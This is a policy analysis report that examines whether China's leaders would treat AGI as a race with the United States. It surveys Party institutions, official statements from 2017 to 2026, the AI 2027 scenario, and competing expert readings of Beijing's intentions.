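# Would China's leaders treat AGI as a race? How hawkish officials could shift Chinese AI policy

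## The question, its terms and who decides AI policy in China

The United States and China have the world's two strongest artificial intelligence industries, and each government regards the other as its main rival in AI. Several leading American companies are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. China's government has promoted AI for about a decade, and in July 2017 it set the goal of making the country the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (Triolo and Goodrich, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, 2018). Specialists disagree on whether the Chinese government also wants AGI, and whether it wants to get there before the Americans.

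The question is what would have to change for Xi Jinping, the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, to order a big push toward AGI. A big push is a top-level decision to concentrate money, chips, talent and political priority on reaching the frontier of AI. Besides spending money, China would have to move chips from recommending videos and products to training a few very large models, and make companies that compete fiercely share their secrets. Xi would probably think this worthwhile only if he held three beliefs, and he could easily accept one and doubt the rest. He would need to believe that AGI is close, that coming second would do lasting harm, and that the state could get there sooner by commanding the companies than by leaving them alone.

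Outsiders see almost nothing of such arguments because the Party's top bodies meet in private and publish short summaries. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* is among the most detailed public maps of the system, but he warns that the system's turf wars are very hard to understand from outside and that parts of the map are informed speculation.

### AGI and its Chinese name

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* uses the term for systems that match or exceed human performance across most cognitive tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, which the best models of 2026 arguably achieve already. Because the term is so loose, an adviser can calm a leader by saying that AGI has arrived and little has changed,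 or alarm him by saying that real AGI is two years away.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Compute is the processing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. China is short of compute, partly because US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers. Heide reports in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that Beijing's city government was already describing the need for compute as "urgent" in 2023.

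Chinese texts add a problem of translation, because the term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or AI that is merely general-purpose, as opposed to a program that only recognises faces or plays Go. Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, interviewed Zhu, a prominent Peking University researcher who used the term throughout. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "general purpose AI" because, they explained, Chinese writers usually have in mind a broadly capable AI rather than one that resembles human cognition. But the two meanings can be hard to separate. Zhu wanted a system that could complete unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing and make decisions guided by values, which most English speakers would call AGI.

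Official usage rarely makes clear which meaning is intended. After the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, recommended attention to 通用人工智能 in April 2023, the state-run Economic Daily explained the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", as Heide notes. That could describe either meaning. The term appeared again in March 2026, when half a sentence in the 15th Five-Year Plan mentioned exploring "development paths" for it. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* called this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. A commenter under a forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, objected that Chinese AI plans had used the same words since 2017. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* translated the term as AGI but cautioned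 that it need not carry the English connotations. Counting Beijing's mentions of "AGI" is therefore a poor measure of its ambitions, since the count depends so much on the translator.

### What "race" can mean

The word "race" causes at least as much confusion, because people use it for three situations that need not go together.

The mildest kind of race is general rivalry. Each country wants better AI than the other, more foreign customers and fewer foreign suppliers. China has been in this kind for years, and hardly anyone denies it.

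"Race" can also mean, more specifically, a contest with a finish line. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes the version common in Washington, which holds that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent strategic advantage, so the only rational course is to go as fast as possible and deny the other side chips.

In an emergency national programme, the state takes charge of the work and puts it ahead of other goals. The Party calls pooling national resources behind one technological goal the "whole-nation system" (举国体制) or, in recent documents, the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制).

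China may be competing in AI without treating AGI as the finish line. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Beijing is building up everything from chips to applications, but that its policymakers aim to exploit AI as a general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. The United States shows that a country can compete without an emergency programme. The Trump administration called its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race", and QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) compares the thinking behind it to the space race, but private companies do most of the building and pay for it. Brookings puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. A state can also mobilise for something other than AGI. Trivium China reported that the drafters of China's five-year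 plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve technological self-reliance. The same plan gave general AI half a sentence.

Of the three, the finish line is the most open to dispute, because it depends on how the technology behaves. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that a country can gain a permanent lead only if there is a breakthrough that it can then defend. The usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, so that progress speeds up and a lead of a few months grows into one that nobody can close. Without such a breakthrough, the second country gets there a little later and the rivalry continues. CNAS adds that the country that gets AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, which may not always work. So a Chinese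 leader could be convinced that AI matters and still see no reason to race.

### How *AI 2027* imagines the change

The best-known depiction of Beijing changing its mind about AGI is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. One chapter is titled "Mid 2026: China Wakes Up".

At the start of the chapter, export controls and a lack of government support have left China with about 12% of the world's AI compute, much of it older and harder to work with. The leading Chinese company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind its American rival. The unnamed General Secretary has wanted to strengthen physical manufacturing and distrusts software companies. Then hawks in the Party warn him that "the growing race towards AGI can no longer be ignored", and he commits to "the big AI push he had previously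 tried to avoid".

He then begins a full emergency programme to nationalise AI research. At first the companies only share ideas while they finish their existing work, but over a year the best researchers merge into a collective under DeepCent that pools data, algorithms and computing. China builds a Centralized Development Zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and secure housing for the researchers. The collective now uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone. Meanwhile, the intelligence agencies plan to steal an American model, and some Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan.

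The often-repeated claim that the zone holds about 10% of the world's AI compute, roughly as much as one top American lab, comes from a separate summary on the AI Futures Project site, not from the chapter. The chapter's figures for mid-2026 give a smaller share, half of 12%, or about 6%. In the summary, all of China's new chips go to the zone, while in the chapter only most of them do. The numbers may describe different moments, since the zone keeps growing in the story, but they should not be treated as interchangeable.

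None of this is evidence about the real Politburo. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story by asking repeatedly what would happen next, and they concede that "much of this is guesswork". Nor do its dates match their later forecasts. In the story an AI that outperforms the best human programmers exists by March 2027, whereas in a later update from the AI Futures Project Kokotajlo's median date for a similar milestone was mid-2028. (How the chapter compares with what China actually did in 2026 is a separate matter.)

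The chapter is still useful because it describes a specific mechanism, in which hawks inside the Party persuade a reluctant leader by appealing to rivalry with America. But it has too little detail about the hawks, who get a single sentence. It omits their names and offices, what they told the General Secretary that he had not heard before, and who argued against them.

### Hawks, security hardliners and the cautious approach

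In this report, a hawk is an official or adviser who wants China to treat frontier AI as a contest with the United States and to accept high cost and risk to move faster. Officials who are hostile to the United States are not necessarily hawks in this sense, because they can take a hard line on Taiwan or chips and still think AGI is a Silicon Valley fad.

Security hardliners can sound like hawks, but their first concern is the Party's hold on power, which may lead them to want AI slowed or restricted as readily as accelerated. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (September 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as a new strategic battleground among major powers, a phrase that could come from a hawk. But most of his argument concerned hostile forces using generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply within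 China, which he called "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security". He called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control risks. A minister with these worries might back a big push on AI if he thought American AI threatened the regime, but oppose one if he thought Chinese AI did.

Both would have to displace or bend the cautious approach, which supports AI steadily but puts applications, regulation and cost control ahead of reaching AGI first. This approach is mainly concerned with diffusion, the spread and everyday use of a technology, rather than with inventing its most advanced form. According to an essay in American Affairs, perhaps the most influential Chinese view is that AI is a general-purpose technology much like electricity, a view best stated in *AI Superpowers*, the 2018 book by the entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee. On this view, being first to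 build the most powerful AI matters less than putting AI to use across the economy. People who think this way can still be intensely competitive. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* describes China as racing to embed AI throughout its economy as quickly as possible.

### Who decides

Power in China lies with the Party. Government ministries answer to it, Sheehan explains, either through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside them. The general secretary is at the top, alongside the Politburo Standing Committee, a handful of men who each oversee a broad area of policy. Below them is the full Politburo, which brings together senior people from the Party, the state and the army and had 24 members in 2023, according to Heide. It generally meets once a month to discuss policy proposals and check progress on earlier ones, according to the Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China*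 (2026). An order for a big push toward AGI would almost certainly need Xi's personal backing. Outsiders do not know how freely the other leaders argue with him before such decisions.

Party commissions sit between these leaders and the ministries, and the Central Science and Technology Commission is probably the most important one for a national AGI effort. The Party revived it in 2023, moving control of science policy from a ministry to the Party itself. IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute, counts this as one of the steps Xi has taken to tighten command of the whole science system. The commission's chair is Ding Xuexiang, a Standing Committee member and executive vice-premier. His role was not public at first. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body*, identified it in 2024 from a state news report of a speech to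 scientists. The Ministry of Science and Technology serves as the commission's office. It advises the leadership on where technology is heading and helps to fund major national projects, so an argument that AGI is near could readily reach the leadership through it.

The State Council, the executive branch of the government, is where the big development plans come from. It issued the 2017 plan, and in August 2025 the State Council (2025) launched AI Plus, a programme for spreading AI through the economy, public services and government. Two of the bodies under it matter most for carrying out such plans:

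- The National Development and Reform Commission is the economic planner. It has a large say over funding, runs projects to build and connect data centres, and leads the implementation of AI Plus. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and exposed an alarming gap with the United States, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across ministries. That role has never been made formal, and Sheehan is unsure how well it works.
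- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses of AI and much of the technical work behind standards and testing.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices the internet, also regulates AI. It has written most of the binding rules, and companies must register their models with it and have them tested before release. For years it mainly checked whether a model might produce politically unwelcome text. Lately its subordinate bodies have also turned their attention to cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The agency is close to the top leadership because it is the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. If China's leaders pushed hard for AGI, the agency could slow the effort, or they could simply order it to approve models.

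Chen's Ministry of State Security is China's foreign intelligence service and also helps test AI for cyber vulnerabilities. It presumably shapes what the leadership hears about progress inside American labs, although no public document shows what it reports.

The army answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi heads. The commission has an Equipment Development Department and a Science and Technology Committee, both created in the military reforms that began in 2015. Xi also leads a separate Party commission on sharing technology between military and civilian industry, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. Military officers currently hold few seats from which to press for AGI as a weapon, though they seem likely to favor it. By October 2026, purges had reduced the Central Military Commission to Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, and had left the Politburo with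 no army member until it admitted Zhang that month, as Wu (2026) reported in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo and seeks to strengthen party discipline*. Zhang's other post is in military discipline, not technology.

Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance build the leading models, not these bodies. The companies are private in the sense that the state does not own them, but it has many ways to pressure them. Triolo and Goodrich observed in 2018 that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. There are also state-backed institutes, such as the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 2020 and has support from the city and the science ministry. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* treats it as a flagship of a state pursuit of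 AGI. But to order a big push like the one in *AI 2027*, Xi would have to take over, or at least redirect, work that others started and pay for.

### Study sessions

Much of what outsiders know about the leaders' view of AI comes from the Politburo's collective study sessions, which are separate from its monthly policy meetings. Each session lasts about two hours, most of which is a lecture by an expert, usually an academic. Xi then makes closing remarks, and Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes a summary of them. The session of 25 April 2025 was about AI, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is the official record.

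The format of the Politburo's collective study sessions makes it unlikely that a lecturer would change Xi's mind. AEI notes that Xi picks the topics, and that officials choose the expert and shape the lecture to his priorities. An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk reports that one professor needed more than three months to prepare and that there can be up to three dress rehearsals. The East Asian Institute's *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2020) argues that under Xi the sessions have become more "policy signalling or political charade" than real learning.

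Study sessions are better evidence of what Xi has already concluded than of any debate. They can also precede action. According to ChinaTalk, a 2019 session on blockchain supplied language for an industry ministry policy in 2021, and a July 2023 session on military governance came before a purge of generals that December. If Xi came to share the hawks' view of AGI, the wider Party could plausibly find out through a study session, but the hawks would have had to persuade him months earlier.

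Before its 2025 session on AI, the Politburo had last held one in October 2018. ChinaTalk points out that each session came about two and a half years after a foreign shock. The 2018 session followed the AlphaGo program's win over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the 2025 session followed the launch of ChatGPT. Policy can change much faster than the Politburo schedules these sessions. AI agents had been popular for only a few months when they appeared in the March 2026 five-year plan, according to Trivium China.

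## What China's leaders have said about AGI, and two readings of it

Chinese leaders often talk about AI but rarely mention AGI. The debate over what they want therefore relies on a few phrases in official texts, which are easier to interpret when readers know who issued each text and what else it said.

### The record from 2017 to 2026

The State Council issued the *New Generation AI Development Plan* in July 2017, so it ranks as a government plan, not a Politburo decision. Its goal of leading the world in AI innovation by 2030 does not depend on AGI. The plan lists general AI as a research topic, which Jamestown Foundation translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Jamestown also points to a line about AI with "strong generalization capabilities", but this is weak evidence, since generalisation in machine learning usually just means handling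 unfamiliar data. The follow-up was also modest. According to ChinaTalk, the government spent about $300 million on a much-advertised "AI megaproject", which ended up funding dozens of small research projects.

Xi spoke of AI in competitive terms as early as October 2018. At a Politburo study session that month, he described it as a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition and urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of its frontier. His talk of AI rivalry today therefore doesn't necessarily mean he has changed his mind.

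In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo recommended paying attention to 通用人工智能 (general AI) and asked for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to ChinaTalk, this was the first time the top leaders had used the term, and Party newspapers usually follow such announcements with clarifications. A couple of months later, an article in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, distinguished general AI from specialised AI that performs one task, and said general AI was still in its "early stages".

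That article could support either side, though sceptics rely heavily on it because it seems to show that the Politburo only meant versatile software. Chan (2026) translates the key passage from People's Daily in *Does China care about AGI?*, an issue of his newsletter High Capacity. The passage gives "strong AI" as another name for general AI and describes it as able to "generalize and make inferences in a human-like way". Strong AI usually means something close to AGI. But the newspaper's example is a system that takes in text, images and speech and draws on related experience to solve a new task, which the chatbots of 2026 arguably do already.

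The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then made general AI a focus of a new funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Some of the projects aimed at data centres with just 1,024 GPUs. Whatever the Politburo had meant, the ministry did not treat it as an order to build a machine smarter than people.

The Politburo then devoted a study session to AI in April 2025, and the official account does not mention AGI. The headline Xinhua published was a call for the country to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications". Xi said that to "seize this critical moment and win superiority" in AI, China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, advanced chips and foundational software. He wanted companies to lead innovation. He also warned of "unprecedented risks" and asked for systems to monitor the technology and respond to emergencies.

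Specialists drew very different conclusions from this page, though they disagree less than it seems. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the session, Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was struck by how little had changed since 2018. She found nothing about large language models, agents or superintelligence, and noted that the lecturer was a computer-vision researcher of an older school. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China thinks it can win through adoption. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought the leadership was responding to what it likely sees as an existential threat from falling behind, and summed this up as "game on for AI supremacy". But he was commenting on the passage about chips and software, where Xi does sound urgent, and a leader can be desperate for domestic chips without having any view about AGI.

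The State Council's AI Plus programme followed in August 2025. It calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and to be used everywhere by 2035. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats these numbers as signals to officials and companies about where to put their effort, not as targets that anyone will enforce. The targets also measure use rather than capability, so China could reach 90% with mediocre models or miss it even after building AGI. Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in the programme and compares it with "Internet Plus", a 2015 initiative to spread the internet through the economy.

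Xi used stronger language about AI on 20 January 2026. He told ministers at the Central Party School that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation", as Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) reports, and called for a whole-nation approach to the bottlenecks in Chinese technology. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and the early internet, both of which took decades to change the world, and named quantum computing and biotechnology as frontier technologies alongside it. He also told the officials that "we must not blindly or recklessly rush in all at once". He was speaking at a seminar on the coming five-year plan, and the text of his speech, which the Party journal Qiushi printed at the end of April, opens with the merits of five-year plans in general. Without this context, the phrase "epoch-making" could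 come from someone who has just been persuaded about AGI.

Ten days after that speech, the Politburo held a study session on "future industries". In *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Planning ahead for future industries"), Xi (2026) told his colleagues that these technologies change quickly and make decisions risky, and that leaders who do not follow them are like blind men feeling an elephant. He asked for central leadership strong enough to stop departments from scattering their efforts, and for preparation against technology running out of control. In February, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council session on AI, where he called for large-scale commercial use and forward planning for new technical pathways. Within about three weeks, China's two most senior leaders had both discussed where the technology might go next, though neither account shows them expecting AGI soon.

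### The line in the five-year plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026, guides policy until 2030. It does contain the reported line about AGI. A section on improving models and algorithms encourages innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence, then adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". The next sentence is about developing general and industry-specific models side by side and putting them into use.

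One argument for playing down the line, that "AGI" is a foreign mistranslation, has weakened because Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translates the phrase as "artificial general intelligence". However, an English-language editor at the state news agency may simply have used the usual equivalent. Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), still prefers "general-purpose AI". Her stronger evidence is that the government's annual work report, which went to the legislature on the same day, did not mention AGI. She infers that general AI is a goal important enough to mention in a five-year plan but not urgent enough for a one-year plan. Trivium China reads the verb "explore" as a hedge by officials who are not yet convinced that making current models bigger is the only route to more general AI.

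Costigan calls the line the closest that the plan gets to AGI, but two other passages could also qualify. A list of frontier science projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", though under brain science rather than AI. The chapter on computing calls for feasibility studies of ultra-large computing clusters, which any serious attempt at AGI would presumably need. These studies would be only an early step towards building such clusters, but their inclusion shows that someone has raised the idea.

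Other parts of the plan suggest different priorities. It uses the military language of seizing the "commanding heights" (制高点) in AI, but in reference to industrial application. Its "extraordinary measures" cover chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, new materials and biomanufacturing, but not AI models. In the same DigiChina collection, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan, and notes language about winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". AI as a whole has plainly risen to the top of the government's agenda, but general AI has gone only from one passing mention in 2017 to one or two in 2026.

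### The case that AGI is already central

The Jamestown Foundation objects to this way of counting. It says the Party has called the whole field "new-generation AI" since 2017, and because the 2017 plan included generalisable intelligence, every later use of the name includes that goal. Local governments then set up programmes to pursue it. In 2023 Beijing's city government promised to pool computing from several clouds, fund research on large models and explore embodied and brain-inspired systems as new paths to AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a contest with more than 300 teams. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a centre for AGI software in 2024, and by April 2025 Shanghai was running a programme with five named branches of AGI. In Jamestown's view, AI Plus then tied the goal to national targets.

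Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Chan has read some of the local documents and finds that they use "AI" and "general AI" almost interchangeably and offer the same support for data, computing and applications as any other Chinese AI policy. A larger problem is that Jamestown treats Xi's silence about AGI as evidence of support for it. Xi did not mention AGI in 2018 or in April 2025, yet Jamestown says that his 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions" and that his 2025 omission was "a tacit endorsement". If leaders endorse AGI whether or not they mention it, it is hard to imagine a speech that could count against the theory.

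But one of the article's arguments survives these objections. It is that spreading AI through the economy and pushing the frontier are parts of the same strategy, so evidence of the first is not evidence against the second. Deployment brings in revenue and political support, which help sustain the research. Deployment, such as putting robots in factories, may even be part of the research. In its study of AI in Wuhan, CSET, the Georgetown centre, describes how exposing AI to real-world problems supports progress towards general AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Z.ai, who imagines giving an artificial brain hands and feet, letting it act, and feeding the results back so that it learns.

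So leaders who stress applications may well want AGI too, but it is less clear that they would race to build it. If they expect general intelligence to grow out of years of practical use, they have reason to be patient and little reason to move the country's chips into one giant training run.

American AI companies make a bolder version of the claim. OpenAI has said that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". That date matches the 2017 plan, but the plan's goal for 2030 is not AGI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that the United States could lead the world if it reaches AGI before China. The companies have an interest in Washington believing them. According to The Wire China, they have cited the race in asking for more energy infrastructure, an end to state-level regulation and access to copyrighted data.

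The companies could be right despite their commercial interest, and some people in Washington with nothing to sell have also accepted the idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that key members of the Biden administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared. But the companies' expertise is in building models, which may help them greatly in judging how valuable AGI would be to China but gives them very little insight into what the Politburo thinks.

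### The case that China is not racing

In early 2025, an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk set out the opposing arguments as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The contributor defines taking AGI seriously as believing that AI will surpass people at essentially all mental work within years, not decades, and that this justifies enormous investment now. This is a demanding test, and the right one for judging whether China's leaders would treat AGI as a race.

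The Believer's best evidence is recent: within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough, its founder Liang Wenfeng had met both Li Qiang and Xi. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI and that the technology was a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The Skeptic answers that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the most prestigious seats at Xi's meeting, and that Liang's conversation with Li, supposedly about the government's work plan for the year, produced little beyond AI-enabled phones and wider use of large models. Ding Xuexiang, who runs the Party's science commission, had meanwhile said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer says this was diplomacy meant to calm the Americans. That may be so, but the Believer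 still has to explain why China accepted the real setback of licensing rules that kept Baidu's chatbot from the general public for months in 2023.

ChinaTalk sides with the Skeptic because it finds no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon and no central push to build it. It says this conclusion applies only to the time of writing. It also objects to framing the question as if China had a single view, since several founders of AI companies dream of AGI while most officials want practical results.

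DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax all talk openly about reaching AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has described a path through AGI to a superintelligence that improves itself. Chan offers three reasons why Chinese officials don't share this enthusiasm. First, people in China are less sure that today's methods lead to AGI, and even the country's most ambitious executives avoid the very short timelines common in California. Second, they seldom assume that the winner takes all. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a conference that once somebody has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes do better. Third, policymakers see AI as one more general-purpose technology, like the internet, which Chan notes nobody "won".

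If he is right about the second reason, it matters more than the others for whether Xi could change his mind. A leader who learns that AGI is only two years away has no reason to panic if he also believes China would catch up a year later.

Loke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University made a similar argument in The Wire China in September 2025. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers see current AI as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI, and that the top leaders have never made AGI a national target. They think the Party's 2024 resolution on reform best shows the leaders' priorities. It covers economic development, technological chokepoints and, among many other things, a system for overseeing AI safety. They found no sign of anything like a Manhattan Project, and they write that the race to AGI is between American companies.

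These authors also have a stake in their conclusion, since they want Washington to cooperate with Beijing on AI risks, and China would be a better partner if it were not racing. Their work is not entirely independent either. Chan takes his reading of the 2023 People's Daily article from ChinaTalk, and Loke contributed to both The Wire China's essay and the DigiChina discussion. The case that China is not racing is fairly strong, but most of it comes from a small group of people reading the same few texts.

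### A verdict in between

The most recent attempt to settle the matter is Jacob Stokes's August 2026 study for CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI*. Stokes examines four ways of interpreting whether and how far China is pursuing AGI, and thinks its approach is best understood as a messy, still-developing mixture of all four. He says AGI is "moving up the priority list" of Beijing's AI policy, but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

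The five-year plan gave general AI a very small place in national policy for the next five years, which roughly fits the verdict of "rising but not central". Of these sources, only Stokes could take the plan into account, because Jamestown, ChinaTalk and The Wire China all published in 2025 and Chan's newsletter came out in February 2026, before the plan was adopted. Chan apparently did not think the plan changed much, since he told Congress a month after its adoption that AGI was not Beijing's aim.

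### How much the words can prove

The vagueness of Party language is partly deliberate. A phrase like "win superiority in the field of AI" doesn't commit Xi to anything he could later fail to deliver. It also lets the industry ministry think he means factories and DeepSeek think he means AGI, without anyone having to correct either of them. This vagueness suits a leadership that hasn't made up its mind about AGI, but it would also suit one that has and doesn't want to say so, and we can't tell which is true from the wording alone.

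The term AGI has also spread much further than the policies behind it. Once the Politburo had mentioned general AI, local officials had good reason to apply the term to whatever they were already doing. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype, and advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to decide first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. Song-Chun Zhu directs the Beijing institute that Jamestown presents as a flagship of the state's pursuit of AGI. In an interview transcribed in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he complains that most company people who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the term to raise money. His own project is a virtual child called Tong Tong, who began in a small room with some toys and now does chores and solves problems in a simulated town. This is not what OpenAI has in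 mind when it warns that China wants to overtake it, so even a sincere, state-backed Chinese AGI programme need not be pursuing the same goal as American companies.

That leaves the possibility of a secret programme. Geopolitechs, whose author attends many dialogues between Chinese and Western experts, argues that official reticence encourages this suspicion, because Americans talk about AGI often, hear little back, and start to wonder what China is hiding. Chan replies that a government trying to conceal its interest would be unlikely to let so many institutes put AGI in their names or so many executives discuss it in interviews. This is a good argument against a total cover-up, but a weaker one against a small classified project, which could stay hidden despite all the public talk.

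Actions are better evidence of a large project than words. Chan suggests that a government racing to build AGI would import as many Nvidia H200 chips as it could get, take over data centres from companies like Alibaba and Tencent, and stop Chinese labs from giving their best models away. In February 2026 he saw none of this. The data centre test is the most convincing, because it is hard to think of an emergency programme that would leave the country's chips scattered. The other two tests would detect only a government in a great hurry. If Xi expected a contest lasting ten years, he might well limit American chips now to build up Chinese ones. He might also keep models open while China is behind, since openness attracts users abroad, and close them once China takes the lead.

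There are some signs that China's position on open models is shifting. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of Shanghai's annual AI conference in July, found that lab leaders felt no government pressure to close their models, and Xi again praised open source in his speech there. But press reports at the time indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models. Such restrictions would remove a piece of evidence that sceptics often cite against a race to AGI, though they would not prove that there is one.

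Silence in the Chinese press is even weaker evidence of what China's leaders think than silence from officials. Early Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* left out the race between the United States and China. That omission doesn't show that the Party doesn't think in those terms, or that it does and would rather not discuss it. Chinese editors don't need instructions to be careful with a story in which Party members discuss invading Taiwan. The coverage reflects what seemed safe to print in the weeks after publication, and the Politburo may have had no part in that decision.

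Even after these allowances, each side has documents it struggles to explain. If AGI has been central since 2017, it is strange that Xi chaired a whole session on AI in April 2025 without the official account mentioning AGI, that AI Plus set targets only for the use of AI, and that the work report of March 2026 left AGI out. Jamestown can explain any one of these as Party habit, but it is harder to explain all three that way. The sceptics have more trouble with the Politburo's statement of April 2023. They have to suppose that the leaders took up the most discussed idea in AI at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT but meant something duller by it, and that People's Daily then wrote "strong AI" by accident or loosely. They also have to explain why the drafters of the five-year plan included general AI when they could easily have left it out. *China declares AGI development to be a part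 of 5-year plan* suggests that the drafters probably did not understand what they were writing about. If that is true, it is important, because it would mean that they had not rejected the idea of AGI either.

The sceptics' reading is easier to defend. Each text that counts against it shows that someone near the top is interested in general AI, which most sceptics would accept. Nothing in the published record from 2017 to March 2026 shows that Xi thinks AGI is near or thinks that coming second would do lasting harm.

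## Which officials and advisers press for a race or for caution, and how they reach Xi

If Xi does not yet believe that AGI is close, or that coming second would do lasting harm, somebody would have to persuade him. Several officials and scholars might try, since they write about AI as a contest between great powers, but most of them want something other than a race to AGI.

### Voices of urgency

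Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, is well placed to make the hawks' case, since his ministry serves as the office of the Party's science commission. In a 2024 essay he called AI "the new focus of global great power competition" and the "largest variable" in the reordering of national strength. But according to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety in China, he also asked for equal emphasis on development and governance, praised Britain's AI safety summit and favoured more international cooperation. He complained that badly designed rules could suppress innovation, which is an argument for lighter regulation and would require almost no state spending. He mentioned general AI only in passing.

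Gao Wen, who heads Pengcheng Laboratory, comes closer to being a hawk. His February 2025 article in People's Daily, quoted by ChinaTalk, combined talk of great-power rivalry with the claim that strong AI is on its way. A hawk needs both, because rivalry alone doesn't explain why China should hurry. But Gao didn't say when strong AI would arrive, and as the head of a large laboratory he has an obvious interest in a national programme.

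According to one unconfirmed account, Song-Chun Zhu, the Beijing scientist with the virtual child, urged the state to pursue AGI as it once pursued nuclear weapons. If it is true, he would be the clearest hawk of all, though his programme would presumably follow his own theory of intelligence.

Di Dongsheng, a deputy dean at Renmin University, wants China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to sign up as many countries as possible for Chinese AI, "even at a loss if necessary". He often talks with officials from the planning commission and the industry and foreign ministries, according to the newsletter Sinification, which translated his September 2025 essay on AI rivalry. Di sounds hawkish, but he thinks the singularity, the point at which AI shoots past human abilities, may never arrive, and he compares Americans who expect it to Daoists seeking immortality. He predicts that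 the AI bubble will burst after a final mania in the second half of the 2020s. If Xi took his advice, China would spend heavily on cheap AI for export and might have less left for a giant training run at home.

The bluntest statement comes from an unnamed government adviser quoted in *Why China's government worries about AI* (2026), who said that winning the AI race is "life or death" for the Party. The adviser was describing the Party's priorities rather than recommending a policy, and did not say what winning would mean.

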